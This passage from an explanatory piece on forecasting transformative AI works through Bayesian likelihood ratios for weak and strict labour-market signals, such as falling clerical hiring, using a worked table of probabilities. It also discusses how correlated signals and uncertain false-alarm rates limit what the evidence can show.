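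In a hypothetical set of 1,000 possible futures, 200 include transformative AI. The weak pattern appears in 160 of those 200 and in 400 of the other 800, so 160 of the 560 futures with the weak pattern, or about 29%, include transformative AI. The strict pattern appears in 60 of the 200 and in 24 of the 800, so 60 of the 84 futures with the strict pattern, or about 71%, include transformative AI.

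| | Weak pattern | Strict pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if transformative AI is coming | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Probability if it is not | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Likelihood ratio if the pattern appears | 1.6 | 10 |
| Belief if the pattern appears | 29% | 71% |
| Belief if it does not appear | 9% | 15% |

The strict pattern is strong evidence when it appears, because it rarely happens for other reasons. But most futures with transformative AI would not show it either, so its absence lowers the forecaster's estimate only from 20% to about 15%. The absence of the weak pattern lowers it to 9%, because nearly every future with transformative AI would show at least some loss of clerical hiring. The weak pattern is therefore more useful when it is missing. In this example, the strict pattern appears in only 84 of 1,000 futures, so a forecaster who waits for it will usually not see it.

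A drop in the number of young clerks and customer service workers is close to the weak pattern. Economists expect clerical work to be among the first to shrink by 2030 whether AI improves slowly or rapidly, so we can learn little from that decline about how fast AI is improving.

Several weak signals can add up to a strong one, but only if they are independent. Five independent signals, each with a ratio of 1.6, would have a combined ratio of about 10.5 (1.6 to the fifth power), which is as strong as the strict pattern. But when payroll records, household surveys and job adverts all show weak hiring of young office workers, they are mostly measuring the same event. If high interest rates caused it, all three would be misleading. The patterns in the table of thresholds also overlap, since a fall in analytical jobs removes some of the jobs that displaced clerks might have moved into.

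The forecaster's answer depends heavily on the 0.03, which is the hardest number to estimate. If the strict pattern actually appears in 10% of periods without transformative AI, seeing it would raise the forecaster's belief to 43% instead of 71%. These rates are hard to tell apart using history, because the occupational record that Deming and colleagues use covers only the 14 decades from 1880 to 2020. Even if a false alarm had a 10% chance of happening in each decade, there would be a 23% chance of seeing none in all 14.
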